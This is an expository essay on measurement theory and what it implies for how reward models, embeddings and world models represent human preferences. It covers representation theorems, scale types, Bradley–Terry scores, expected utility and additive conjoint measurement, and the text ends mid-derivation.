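# Measurement Theory and the Representation of Human Values in Learned Models

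## What does it mean to represent values faithfully?

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers, or other mathematical objects, can represent things in the world and the relations among them. Those things may share only some of the properties of the numbers assigned to them. Sixty is twice thirty, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives this example and another that is closer to human judgment. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 7.

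Measurement theory developed around physics and then psychology. Its questions now also arise in artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and the training turns those judgments into numbers. We can ask whether the numbers match the judgments, and how much of the information they seem to contain came from the judgments at all. A problem of the same form arises when a nurse thinks about a patient's health in human concepts, while an AI system may describe the same patient in terms it has learned from data. To have the system protect the patient's health, we must find what in its description corresponds to "health", if anything does.

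### Structures and the maps between them

A relational structure is a set of objects together with the relations among them. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, suggest thinking of each relation as a complete set of yes-or-no answers to one question, asked about every pair of objects (or every triple, if the relation takes three).

Rigid rods are the standard example. Lay two rods side by side with one end of each aligned, and write a ≽ b if rod a reaches at least as far as rod b at the other end. Lay them end to end instead and they make a longer rod, written a ∘ b. The rods, the comparison ≽ and the joining ∘ form one relational structure. The positive real numbers, with ≥ and +, form another. To measure length is to find a function f from rods to numbers that meets two conditions:

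- a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b);
- f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

Such a function is a homomorphism, a map that carries relations in one structure to matching relations in the other. It may assign the same number to several rods, since different rods can have the same length.

The definition needs "if and only if" because a condition in only one direction can lose or invent preferences. If a ≽ b means "a is at least as good as b", a function f that scores every item 5 satisfies "if a ≽ b, then f(a) ≥ f(b)" for every pair, but nobody could recover any preferences from the scores. The reverse condition alone, "if f(a) ≥ f(b), then a ≽ b", rules out the constant score unless the person is indifferent to everything. But it allows f to give 3 and 4 to two items that the person finds equally good, which invents a preference. Both conditions are needed to prevent the map from losing or inventing relations.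 Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, calls a map that satisfies both a strong homomorphism, also known as a "faithful homomorphism". Scott and Suppes included the two-way condition in their definition from the start, and many later writers just say "homomorphism" and assume it.

### Length and hardness

When does a length function exist? A representation theorem answers questions of this kind: it is a proof that every structure meeting certain stated conditions has a faithful homomorphism into a given target. Bennett and Miller (2023), in *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities*, set out the conditions for length:

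- for any two rods, a ≽ b or b ≽ a (or both, if they match);
- if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c;
- a ∘ (b ∘ c) matches (a ∘ b) ∘ c;
- joining the same rod to both sides never changes a comparison;
- a ∘ b is always longer than a;
- enough copies of a, laid end to end, reach at least as far as b, however short a is;
- if a is longer than b, some rod c makes up the difference, so that a matches b ∘ c.

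If the rods satisfy all seven conditions, a length function f exists. The proof constructs f in roughly the way a ruler measures length. We choose a rod u as the unit and give it the number 1. To find the number for another rod a, we join ten copies of a and count how many copies of u fit alongside. If 14 fit and 15 are too many, f(a) lies between 1.4 and 1.5. Using a hundred copies of a fixes the second decimal place, and so on. The sixth condition ensures that the counting always ends.

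The first six conditions are also necessary, since numbers under ≥ and + obey them. The seventh is not, because rods of length 2, 3, 4 and so on can be measured even though no rod in the collection equals the difference between the 3 and the 2. Conditions like the seventh make the proof easier and require the collection to contain enough objects. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call it "structural" for that reason, and report that a different wording of the sixth condition makes the seventh unnecessary.

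A uniqueness theorem identifies which changes to a faithful homomorphism f leave it faithful. For length, only a change of unit preserves both the order and the sums. For example, assigning u the number 2.54 instead of 1 multiplies every length by 2.54, which converts inches to centimetres.

The Mohs scale of hardness rests on less observed structure. It numbers minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) according to which can scratch which. The scratch test yields only an order, and there is no way to combine two minerals into one whose hardness is the sum of theirs. Any renumbering that keeps the order, such as 1, 2, 3, 50, 51 and upwards for the ten reference minerals, therefore preserves everything the test revealed. Other hardness tests, such as those of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, support scales with meaningful ratios, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to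 Measurement in Science*, so hardness is not by nature a matter of order alone. What a scale can express depends on the relations someone has observed, and a better-designed test may reveal more of them.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

The set of permitted changes defines a scale type. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual names in 1946.

| Scale type | Permitted changes | Example | What survives |
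| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs hardness | order |
| Interval | a new zero and a new unit | Celsius temperature | order, ratios of differences |
| Ratio | a new unit | length, mass | order, ratios |
| Absolute | none | counting people | everything |

Temperature illustrates the second row. Converting 60 °C and 30 °C to Fahrenheit gives 140 °F and 86 °F, so their ratio drops from 2 to about 1.6. Ratios of differences stay the same. The gap from 30 to 60 °C is three times the gap from 20 to 30 °C on both scales, since the two gaps are 30 and 10 degrees in Celsius and 54 and 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

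Suppes proposed in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* that a numerical claim is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every appropriate transformation. The truth of a meaningful claim therefore does not depend on which permitted map someone chose. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) illustrate the idea in *Basic Measurement Theory* with the novelist Stendhal. The claim that Stendhal weighed 150 on a given day has no clear meaning until someone names the unit, but the claim that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen has the same truth value in any unit.

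The same caution applies to the choice of target. Bennett and Miller prove that some length-like structures fit into the rational numbers just as well as into the reals, namely those in which any two objects are whole multiples of some common smaller one. Choosing the reals out of habit is therefore no evidence that length has all the structure the reals have.

### Four answers and their scores

We can apply the same steps to preferences. Suppose a person asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and receives four answers, P, Q, R and S, which make six pairs to compare. The person prefers P to each of the others, finds Q and R equally good, and prefers both of them to S.

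One way to score the answers is to count how many of the four each is at least as good as, including itself. P is at least as good as all four, so it scores 4. Q and R each score 3, and S scores 1. These scores are faithful because, for any two answers, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when its score is at least as high.

Rizza describes another procedure, which builds the scores one item at a time. The first item gets any positive number. If the second item is better, it gets that number plus a half, and if it is worse, it gets half that number. An item that falls between two earlier ones gets their average, and tied items share a number. If P starts at 1, Q and R get 1/2 and S gets 1/4. These scores are also faithful. So are the cubes of the original counts, because cubing is an increasing function.

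| Answer | Count | Rizza's procedure | Count cubed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| Q | 3 | 1/2 | 27 |
| R | 3 | 1/2 | 27 |
| S | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

Every column keeps the order and the tie, but not much else. In the first column P beats Q by 1 and Q beats S by 2, while in the other two columns the gap between P and Q is the larger one. Comparisons with averages can change too. The mean of P and S is 2.5 by the count, which is below Q, but 32.5 after cubing, which is above Q. If someone used these scores to decide between getting Q for certain and an even chance of P or S, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of function. Rizza makes the general point that one can change an average of merely ordinal data at will by stretching or shrinking the numerical gaps.

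The gaps between numbers have meaning only if someone has compared the differences they represent, which the person with the carpet did not do. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who judges whether two sounds differ less in pitch than two others do. This judgment relates four sounds at a time, and a faithful map has to preserve that relation too.

### From Helmholtz to *Foundations of Measurement*

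In an 1887 essay on counting and measuring, Hermann von Helmholtz asked what it objectively means to express relations among real objects in numbers, and under what conditions we may do so. Otto Hölder introduced the subject's method in 1901, which is to state those conditions as axioms and prove the rest. Both were thinking of physical quantities, where there is usually some way to join objects, and the physicist Norman Campbell later made joining a requirement for measurement. Campbell and other British physicists argued before a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that psychologists could not measure sensation because they had no comparable way to join sensations.

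Stevens answered for the psychologists that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement, and that the interesting question is which transformations of the numbers are allowed. In Diez's account, Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell studied the conditions under which numbers apply, Stevens and his school studied scale types, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes combined the two lines of work in a 1951 paper. Suppes and the logician Dana Scott gave the general definitions in 1958, borrowing them from model theory, a branch of logic.

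Later work showed that Campbell had been wrong about joining. Luce and Suppes credit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the first evidence, a 1947 theory of utility based on preferences between gambles. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey went further in 1964, proving that if two factors jointly affect an outcome, as the size of a reward and the delay before it affect how much someone wants it, then suitable orderings of the combinations are enough to put both factors on additive scales. David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky collected these results in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* in 1971, and two more volumes followed in 1989 and 1990. This approach is called the representational theory of measurement.

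### What the theory leaves out

The main complaint against the representational theory of measurement is that real measurement looks nothing like what it describes. Comparisons contain errors, and instruments need calibrating. Two rods that each match a third to the naked eye may fail to match each other, so even the observed relation "same length as" can violate the transitivity the theory requires. The theory assumes that these difficulties have been resolved and starts from a complete list of correct comparisons. Scott and Suppes openly set data collection aside and admitted to the "embarrassing consequence" that the classical analysis of mass requires infinitely many objects.

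Some of the idealisation can be removed. Luce proposed a weaker kind of ordering, the semiorder, for judgments of the form "definitely higher than", in which small differences go unnoticed. Scott and Suppes proved that every finite semiorder has a faithful map into the numbers if "definitely higher" is read as "greater by more than 1". With items at 0, 0.7 and 1.4, neighbours then seem alike but the extremes plainly differ, as happens in people's judgments. But this threshold is fixed, and raters who make mistakes or change their minds would not fit it.

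In *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, Heilmann takes a different approach, treating the theory as a library of theorems about which qualitative relations numbers can represent, rather than as a theory of measuring. The theorems require a well-specified set and well-defined relations, but the objects can be rods, imagined outcomes or a person's future selves. One use of the library is what Heilmann calls backwards engineering, which means starting from numbers already in use and working out what relations would have to hold to justify them. For example, economists discounted the future at numerical rates for decades before Tjalling Koopmans showed, in 1960, what preferences such rates presuppose.

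Rizza thinks the library image gets the history backwards, since laboratory problems prompted many of the theorems, and experiments can refute an axiom. For example, when listeners produce a sound midway in loudness between two others, the result depends on which they heard first, so a theory of such averages can't assume that order is irrelevant. Rizza seems right about the history, but the disagreement doesn't change the theorems, and Heilmann's reading better suits human values, where the numbers usually came first.

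Neglecting error also matters less for proofs that no faithful map exists than for proofs that one does. If no faithful map exists even for perfect comparisons, more careful raters would not help. But a proof that a map exists for perfect comparisons gives little assurance about imperfect ones.

### Reward models, embeddings and world models

Measurement theory has rarely been applied to AI so far. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that people who evaluate AI systems rarely use it, and proposes treating "is at least as capable as" as a relation among systems that a scale of capability would have to preserve. Human values, however, enter AI systems during training rather than evaluation.

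A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single value. They then train another language model, the one that people will use, to write responses that get high numbers. During that training, the reward model stands in for human judgment on a very large number of responses that no human reads.

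The reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. The model long predates its use in AI, and Suppes and Zinnes gave it a section in 1963. The comparisons fall well short of a relational structure in Scott and Suppes's sense, because nobody compares most of the pairs and different people choose differently. Training produces a score for every response whether or not a faithful map exists, so having a score is no evidence that it is faithful. Faithfulness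 to the comparisons also doesn't determine what the comparisons measure. If raters tend to pick the more flattering answer, a faithful score will rank flattery highly. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a good fit between a statistical model and people's answers does not determine which attribute the questionnaire measures.

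A reward model first converts its input, a prompt together with a response, into an embedding, which is a vector of often thousands of numbers. The final layer then typically computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, so two responses may have very different embeddings and the same reward. The embedding thus maps text into a space with many more dimensions than the number line. Measurement theory allows for targets other than the number line, and Luce and Suppes mention geometrical spaces among them, but one has to check whether any particular relation among human values is preserved in the vectors.

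A world model is whatever an AI system uses to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen next. Every world model has an ontology, which is the set of states, objects and features it uses to describe things. A person divides a kitchen into food, tools and people, and thinks of the milk as fresh or sour. A system trained to predict camera images might have no variable for "fresh". It might spread that information over features that track dates, colours and how people behave after drinking the milk, or it might lack the information. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a learned world model corresponds to a human concept.

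Two maps are therefore in question. The first runs from preferences to numbers. Its source is a set of responses, or outcomes more generally, with the relation "is at least as good as", its target is the real numbers with ≥, and it is faithful if

a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

The second runs from one ontology to another. Its source is the set of things a person distinguishes, with the relations that matter to that person, such as "is part of" or "is harmed by", and its target is the set of things the learned model distinguishes. If R is a relation on the human side and S the matching relation in the model, the map h is faithful when

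R(x, y) if and only if S(h(x), h(y)).

Mathematicians have long known the properties of the target in the first case. In the second, nobody wrote the target down, and we also have to work out which S should match which R. Either map can fail because no faithful map exists, or because many exist and differ in a way that matters.

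## When can preferences be captured by a single score?

Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which a single score can faithfully represent preferences. These conditions depend on how many items are being compared and on what the score must preserve. They are easy to meet if the score only has to preserve a ranking. They are stricter if averages of the score must match choices between gambles, or if the score must be a sum of separate scores for several attributes or moments in time.

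As before, a ≽ b means that a is at least as good as b. We also write a ≻ b if a is strictly better, and a ~ b if the two are equally good. The relation ≽ is a weak order if it is complete (for any two items, a ≽ b or b ≽ a) and transitive (if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c). Any relation with a faithful score must be a weak order, because ≥ on numbers is complete and transitive. We still need to find out which weak orders have a faithful score.

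### Finite, countable and uncountable sets

Every weak order on a finite set has such a score, f. We can let f(a) be the number of items that a is at least as good as, including itself, as we did with the four answers about the carpet. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so f(a) ≥ f(b). If a ≽ b is false, then b ≻ a by completeness. By transitivity, b's count includes every item in a's count, plus b itself, which a's count leaves out, so f(b) > f(a). Therefore a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

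Counting breaks down on an infinite set, since an item may be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the set is countable, meaning that we can list its members as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, we can use weights instead. Give x₁ the weight 1/2, x₂ the weight 1/4, x₃ the weight 1/8, and halve the weight each time. Then let

f(a) = the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every k for which a ≽ xₖ.

The weights add up to 1, so every score is finite, and the argument for the finite case still works if we replace "count" with "total weight". For example, suppose x₂ ≻ x₁ ≻ x₃. From these three items alone, x₂ gets 7/8, x₁ gets 5/8 and x₃ gets 1/8. The later items weigh only 1/8 in total, so they can't change this order. Fishburn's *Ordinal measurement* gives a proof of this kind, and Scott and Suppes trace the result to Georg Cantor.

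Some sets are too large to list, such as the points on a line. We can't give every member of such a set a positive weight and still have a finite total. But we may be able to weigh a countable selection of reference items and use them to separate all the rest. The exact condition is that there is a countable set Z of items such that

whenever a ≻ b, some z in Z satisfies a ≽ z ≽ b.

Such a Z is called order-dense. A weak order on a set has a faithful score if and only if the set has a countable order-dense subset. Cantor, Garrett Birkhoff and the economist Gerard Debreu each contributed versions of this theorem.

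The score built from Z gives each member a weight, and the weights halve as before. An item's score includes the weight of z once if the item is at least as good as z, and twice if it is strictly better. Whenever a ≻ b, some z in Z lies between them. If z ~ b, then a is strictly better than z and b is not. If z ≻ b, then a is at least as good as z and b is not. In both cases, a's score includes a weight that b's does not.

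Conversely, if a faithful score f exists, we can find Z using the rational numbers (the fractions), which are countable and include one between any two different numbers. For each pair of rationals with some item's score between them, we put one such item in Z. The scores may also have gaps, where f(a) > f(b) and no item scores in between. For each gap, we add one item with the score f(a). Gaps don't overlap, so each contains a rational that no other gap contains, and there are only countably many gaps.

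A dictionary-style order shows how the condition can fail. Suppose each outcome is a pair of real numbers (x, y), and a person prefers the outcome with the larger x, or the larger y if the x values are equal. If f were a faithful score, f(x, 1) would exceed f(x, 0) for every x, leaving an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because any outcome with a larger x would score higher. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, so there would be at least as many rationals as real numbers, which Cantor proved false. No single score can therefore represent this person's preferences, even though they are complete and transitive.

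Economists usually rule out such cases by assuming that preferences are continuous, so that a small enough change to either outcome never overturns a strict preference. Fishburn notes that topological assumptions like this are sufficient but not necessary for a score to exist. They also allow a score that varies continuously with the outcome.

### What this means for text

A written response is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet. We can list all such strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, and we can list all pairs of a prompt and a response in a similar way. The countable theorem therefore applies. If one judge's comparisons of all possible responses form a weak order, a faithful score exists, no matter how many values the judge is weighing or how subtle they are.

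A single score can capture even the preferences of a judge who ranks answers by honesty and considers wit only to break ties. That rule resembles the dictionary-style order, but it ranks only countably many answers. In practice, a length limit makes the set finite. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could carry out the counting procedure on that many responses, but the proof still applies.

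So if no single score captures some preferences over text, the sheer variety of human values can't be the reason. The cause must be one of these:

- inconsistency, where the judge's comparisons go round in a circle or change from one day to the next;
- incomparability, where the judge can't rank two responses and doesn't consider them equally good either;
- risk, where the score must also guide choices between gambles;
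- pooling, where the comparisons come from several people who disagree;
- a limited class of functions, where a faithful score exists but the network can't compute it.

A single score can preserve a judge's strict preferences even when the judge cannot compare some pairs. Fishburn shows that if the strict preferences on a countable set contain no cycles, there is a score f for which a ≻ b implies f(a) > f(b). The reverse implication can fail, because f may also rank pairs that the judge did not.

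The last cause on the list is easy to overlook because the existence proofs place no limit on how complicated the score may be. A reward model that computes a weighted sum of its embedding must give two responses the same reward if they have the same embedding, even if the judge prefers one of them. A reward stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so it must also produce ties if the judge strictly ranks more responses than that. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) considers the existence of a score too blunt a test of whether a preference is easy to represent, and instead measures how concisely an ordered set of yes-or-no criteria can reproduce the preference. This measure seems more relevant to a network, which has to learn the score from a limited number of examples.

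### Choices between gambles

The ordinal scores for the carpet answers did not settle whether the person would prefer Q for certain or an even chance of P or S. To settle it, someone has to ask the person about gambles. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may be outcomes or lotteries themselves. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms in this notation:

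- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

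We can follow the proof with the carpet example. P is the best answer and S the worst, so we set u(P) = 1 and u(S) = 0. Continuity guarantees a probability p at which the person is indifferent between Q for certain and a gamble that gives P with probability p and S otherwise. Suppose p is 0.8, so we set u(Q) = 0.8. Suppose we then offer a coin flip between Q and S. Independence lets us replace Q with the gamble the person finds equally good, which turns the coin flip into a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of S. The coin flip's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, which equals the chance of P. We can reduce every lottery over the four answers to a gamble between P and S in this way. Independence also implies that a higher chance of P is better, so the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For example, they prefer Q for certain to an even chance of P or S, since 0.8 is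 more than 0.5.

Completeness and transitivity make preferences over lotteries a weak order, but that doesn't guarantee a single score, because even three outcomes allow uncountably many lotteries. Continuity gives each outcome a definite place between the best and the worst, so no outcome is infinitely more important than another. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that without continuity, each outcome may need several numbers. Independence makes the utility of a mixture the probability-weighted average of its components' utilities. For example, if you prefer an apple to a banana, independence requires you to prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. People often violate these axioms in experiments.

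Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, one number per outcome is enough to encode preferences over uncountably many lotteries, as *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out. The theorem requires the gambles to come with their probabilities already specified. Luce and Suppes describe how Leonard Savage removed that requirement in 1954. In Savage's theory, a person chooses between acts whose consequences depend on an unknown state of the world, and from those choices one can construct both a utility function and the person's own probabilities.

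Expected utility matters for reward models because developers train language models to raise the average reward, and a language model produces its responses partly at random. This treats the reward as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. But the people who supplied the comparisons chose between single responses, not between gambles. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gaps between scores from how often people choose one response over another, and those gaps need not match the ones that the same people's choices between gambles would imply. For example, if two answers differ only slightly in quality but everyone can see which is better, the frequencies imply a large gap, while choices between gambles would imply a small one.

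### Adding up separate values

People often judge an answer on several attributes, and a developer may want to score each attribute and add the scores. Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, gives conditions under which the total can represent people's preferences. Debreu had proved a version in 1960 using topology rather than algebra.

Take answers that vary in truthfulness and kindness, each at a low, medium or high level. Suppose a person ranks the nine combinations as follows, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

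| | Low kindness | Medium kindness | High kindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low truthfulness | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium truthfulness | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| High truthfulness | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks themselves are a faithful ordinal score. We also want to know whether we can assign a number f to each level of truthfulness and a number g to each level of kindness so that one combination ranks at least as high as another exactly when its sum f + g is at least as high.

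An additive score requires independence, which here means that the order of the truthfulness levels is the same at every level of kindness, and vice versa. The table passes, because the ranks rise along every row and down every column. But an additive score also requires double cancellation. Write t₁, t₂, t₃ for the levels of truthfulness and k₁, k₂, k₃ for the levels of kindness, from low to high. One case of the condition is:

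if (t₂, k₁) ≽ (t₁, k₂) and (t₃, k₂) ≽ (t₂, k₃), then (t₃, k₁) ≽ (t₁, k₃).

To see why, write the two premises as sums:

- f(t₂) + g(k₁) ≥ f(t₁) + g(k₂);
- f(t₃) + g(k₂) ≥ f(t₂) + g(k₃).

Add them together. Both f(t₂) and g(k₂) now appear on each side and cancel, which leaves f(t₃) + g(k₁) ≥ f(t₁) + g(k₃).

In the table, (t₂, k₁) is preferred to (t₁, k₂), with rank 3 against rank 2, and (t₃, k₂) is preferred to (t₂, k₃), with rank 8 against rank 7. But (t₁, k₃) is preferred to (t₃, k₁), with rank 5 against rank 4. Truthfulness therefore matters more than kindness when going from low to medium and from medium to high, but kindness matters more over the whole range. We can't reproduce these preferences by adding scores for the two attributes, whatever scores or weights we choose.

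If the person swaps ranks 4 and 5, the conflict disappears. We can then score truthfulness at 0, 5 and 8 and kindness at 0, 4 and 6. The totals are 0, 4 and 6 in the first row, 5, 9 and 11 in the second, and 8, 12 and 14 in the third. Sorting these totals gives the new ranking.

For attributes with many levels, Luce and Suppes list the conditions that guarantee an additive score. The combinations must form a weak order and satisfy both independence and the Thomsen condition, a version of double cancellation for indifferences. The levels must also be fine enough, and no difference may be infinitely large compared with another. With three or more attributes, a suitable general form of independence implies the Thomsen condition.

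The proof uses trade-offs to construct a scale with equal steps. We choose a small step in truthfulness, from t₀ to t₁, as the unit. We then find the level of kindness k₁ for which the step from k₀ to k₁ is worth exactly as much, so that (t₁, k₀) ~ (t₀, k₁). Next we find the level of truthfulness t₂ for which (t₂, k₀) ~ (t₁, k₁). The steps from t₀ to t₁ and from t₁ to t₂ both offset the same step in kindness, so they count as equal, and t₂ scores 2. Repeating this marks out equal steps along the whole scale without joining amounts of truthfulness end to end.

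### Why a fixed set of checks can fall short

If an annotator has compared every pair of responses, checking every group of three for violations of transitivity is enough to show whether a score can faithfully represent the ranking. Luce's semiorders, in which small differences go unnoticed, require checking groups of four.

It is harder to check whether preferences fit an additive score, because a large table can satisfy double cancellation and still violate a longer condition, in which more comparisons cancel at once. In *Cancellation Conditions*, Fishburn orders these conditions by the number of distinct pairs they involve. Scott and Suppes had already proved in 1958 that no finite list of such conditions is enough for comparisons of differences.

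Difference judgments have the form "the difference between x and y is no greater than the difference between z and w". An annotator makes one when asked whether A beats B by more than C beats D. Scott and Suppes point out that such judgments can also be inferred from choice frequencies. If 60% of choices favour one response over a second, and 80% favour a third over a fourth, we may take the second difference to be larger. The Bradley–Terry model also specifies the formula that converts a frequency into a difference. Here we require only that larger differences go with larger frequencies.

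Their proof uses a set of ten items. Adapting it to responses, suppose ten responses have these scores:

- lower group: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31;
- upper group: 1024, 1032, 1034, 1050, 1054.

The steps are 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the lower group and 8, 2, 16 and 4 in the upper group, so both groups span 30. Suppose an annotator agrees with these scores in every comparison of differences except two. She judges the span of the lower group to be smaller than that of the upper group and, to be consistent with this, the gap from 1 to 1024 to be smaller than the gap from 31 to 1054. No scores can fit all her judgments. She judges each step in the lower group equal to a different step in the upper group, and any scores that fit those judgments make the two spans equal.

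But if we remove any one response, the remaining nine have a faithful score. Removing a response from the end of a group eliminates the comparison that caused the contradiction. Removing one from the middle merges two steps into a longer one that no longer has to match anything exactly, so the lower group's span can be made slightly smaller. If the matching steps came in the same order in both groups, a smaller set of responses would already produce the contradiction.

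Scott and Suppes give the same construction for every even number of items from ten upwards. They combine it with a criterion due to the logician Robert Vaught to show that no finite list of universal axioms can pick out exactly the finite sets of judgments that have a faithful score. A universal axiom is a statement about all items that does not assert the existence of any further item, such as "for all x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z". A finite list of these axioms contains a limited number of variables, so we can check it by looking only at groups of items up to some fixed size. But whatever that size is, the construction gives a larger set of judgments that has no faithful score, even though every group up to that size has one.

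Luce and Suppes report that R. J. Titiev extended this result to additive conjoint measurement in 1972. Per Lindström strengthened the result for differences by showing that a finite list of elementary axioms fails even if the axioms may assert that certain items exist.

Suppose a company tests its annotators' judgments of "how much better" with a fixed set of consistency checks, each involving at most eight responses. An annotator could pass every possible check of that size and still have given judgments that no score fits. But for any particular set of data, as Luce and Suppes explain, we can write the judgments as linear inequalities and have a computer determine whether they have a solution. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and comparing every pair with every other gives 990 judgments, so the computer looks for ten numbers that satisfy 990 simple conditions, which takes very little time.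 The company should therefore test all the judgments together. For rankings alone, checks on triples are enough.

### Rewards that add up over time

A reward model for a chatbot can score a complete response at once, but an agent that acts over many steps usually receives a reward after each step and learns to maximise the total. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences make this "reward hypothesis" true.

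In this setting, a transition t is one observation followed by one action, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. A goal is a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. One policy, or way of choosing actions, is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's.

If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). We can then define the reward for a step t as the change in utility it causes, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. The rewards along a history sum to the total change in utility, but the agent may have to remember the whole history to compute each one. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to guarantee that such a reward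 exists.

Their idea is that putting a transition t in front of two histories should multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

This equation uses utilities, whereas an axiom about preferences should not. But if we move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t), both sides become expected utilities of lotteries. The axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, requires the person to be indifferent between those two lotteries for all A, B and t:

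- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

When γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a coin flip. The person must not care which of the two histories t delays, even if one is much better than the other.

The reward and the discount follow in a few steps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero of the utility scale free, so set the utility of the empty history to 0. Define the reward r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with A as any history h and B as the empty history. The result is

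u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃),

which is a sum of rewards, each discounted by the transitions before it. The converse also holds, in that any preferences based on such a sum satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean, a system in which a computer checks proofs.

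They also give an algorithm for finding r and γ from preferences. Suppose a person's choices between gambles show that tidying a room once has a utility of 4 and tidying it twice has a utility of 6. Then r = 4. The second tidying added 2, so γ = 2/4 = 0.5. A third tidying must then bring the total to 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. If the person's choices imply a different total, the fifth axiom fails.

The preferences thus determine the discount, so the designer cannot choose it separately. If γ is 1 for every transition, the goal is to maximise total or average reward. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a transition with γ = 0 ends an episode, because rewards after it do not count.

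The fifth axiom excludes some sensible goals. David Abel and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that visits two states and should take a different action in each. If it took action 1 in the first state, action 2 is better in the second, and if it took action 2, action 1 is better. The earlier action reverses the preference, but multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it. Similarly, in conversation, an apology is welcome after a mistake but odd after a correct answer. Including the relevant history in what the reward function observes can solve the problem, because the latest transition then includes the information that the reward depends on.

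Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so people may have rational goals and still choose badly. This defence is reasonable if a designer can state the goal in advance, but it helps less with a reward model, which developers train on people's choices because they can't state the goal.

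## How much of a reward score carries meaning?

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same prompt 2, 1 and −1. We might conclude that the first answer is better than the second, that the gap between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second, or that the first answer is better than an answer to a different prompt that scored 0. Each conclusion needs stronger support from the data than the one before. If two sets of scores represent the preferences equally well, any feature that differs between them can't have come from the preferences. A uniqueness theorem describes how such sets can differ, so it can show which conclusions the data support.

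### What the comparisons determine

If annotators only rank answers and never make a mistake, the scores are ordinal, like those of the carpet answers. Annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so we can even apply a different increasing function to each prompt's scores.

The Bradley–Terry model also uses choice frequencies. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The log-odds of preferring y to another response z are then r(x, y) − r(x, z). Suppose two functions r₁ and r₂ both match these log-odds exactly. Then

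r₁(x, y) − r₁(x, z) = r₂(x, y) − r₂(x, z),

and rearranging gives

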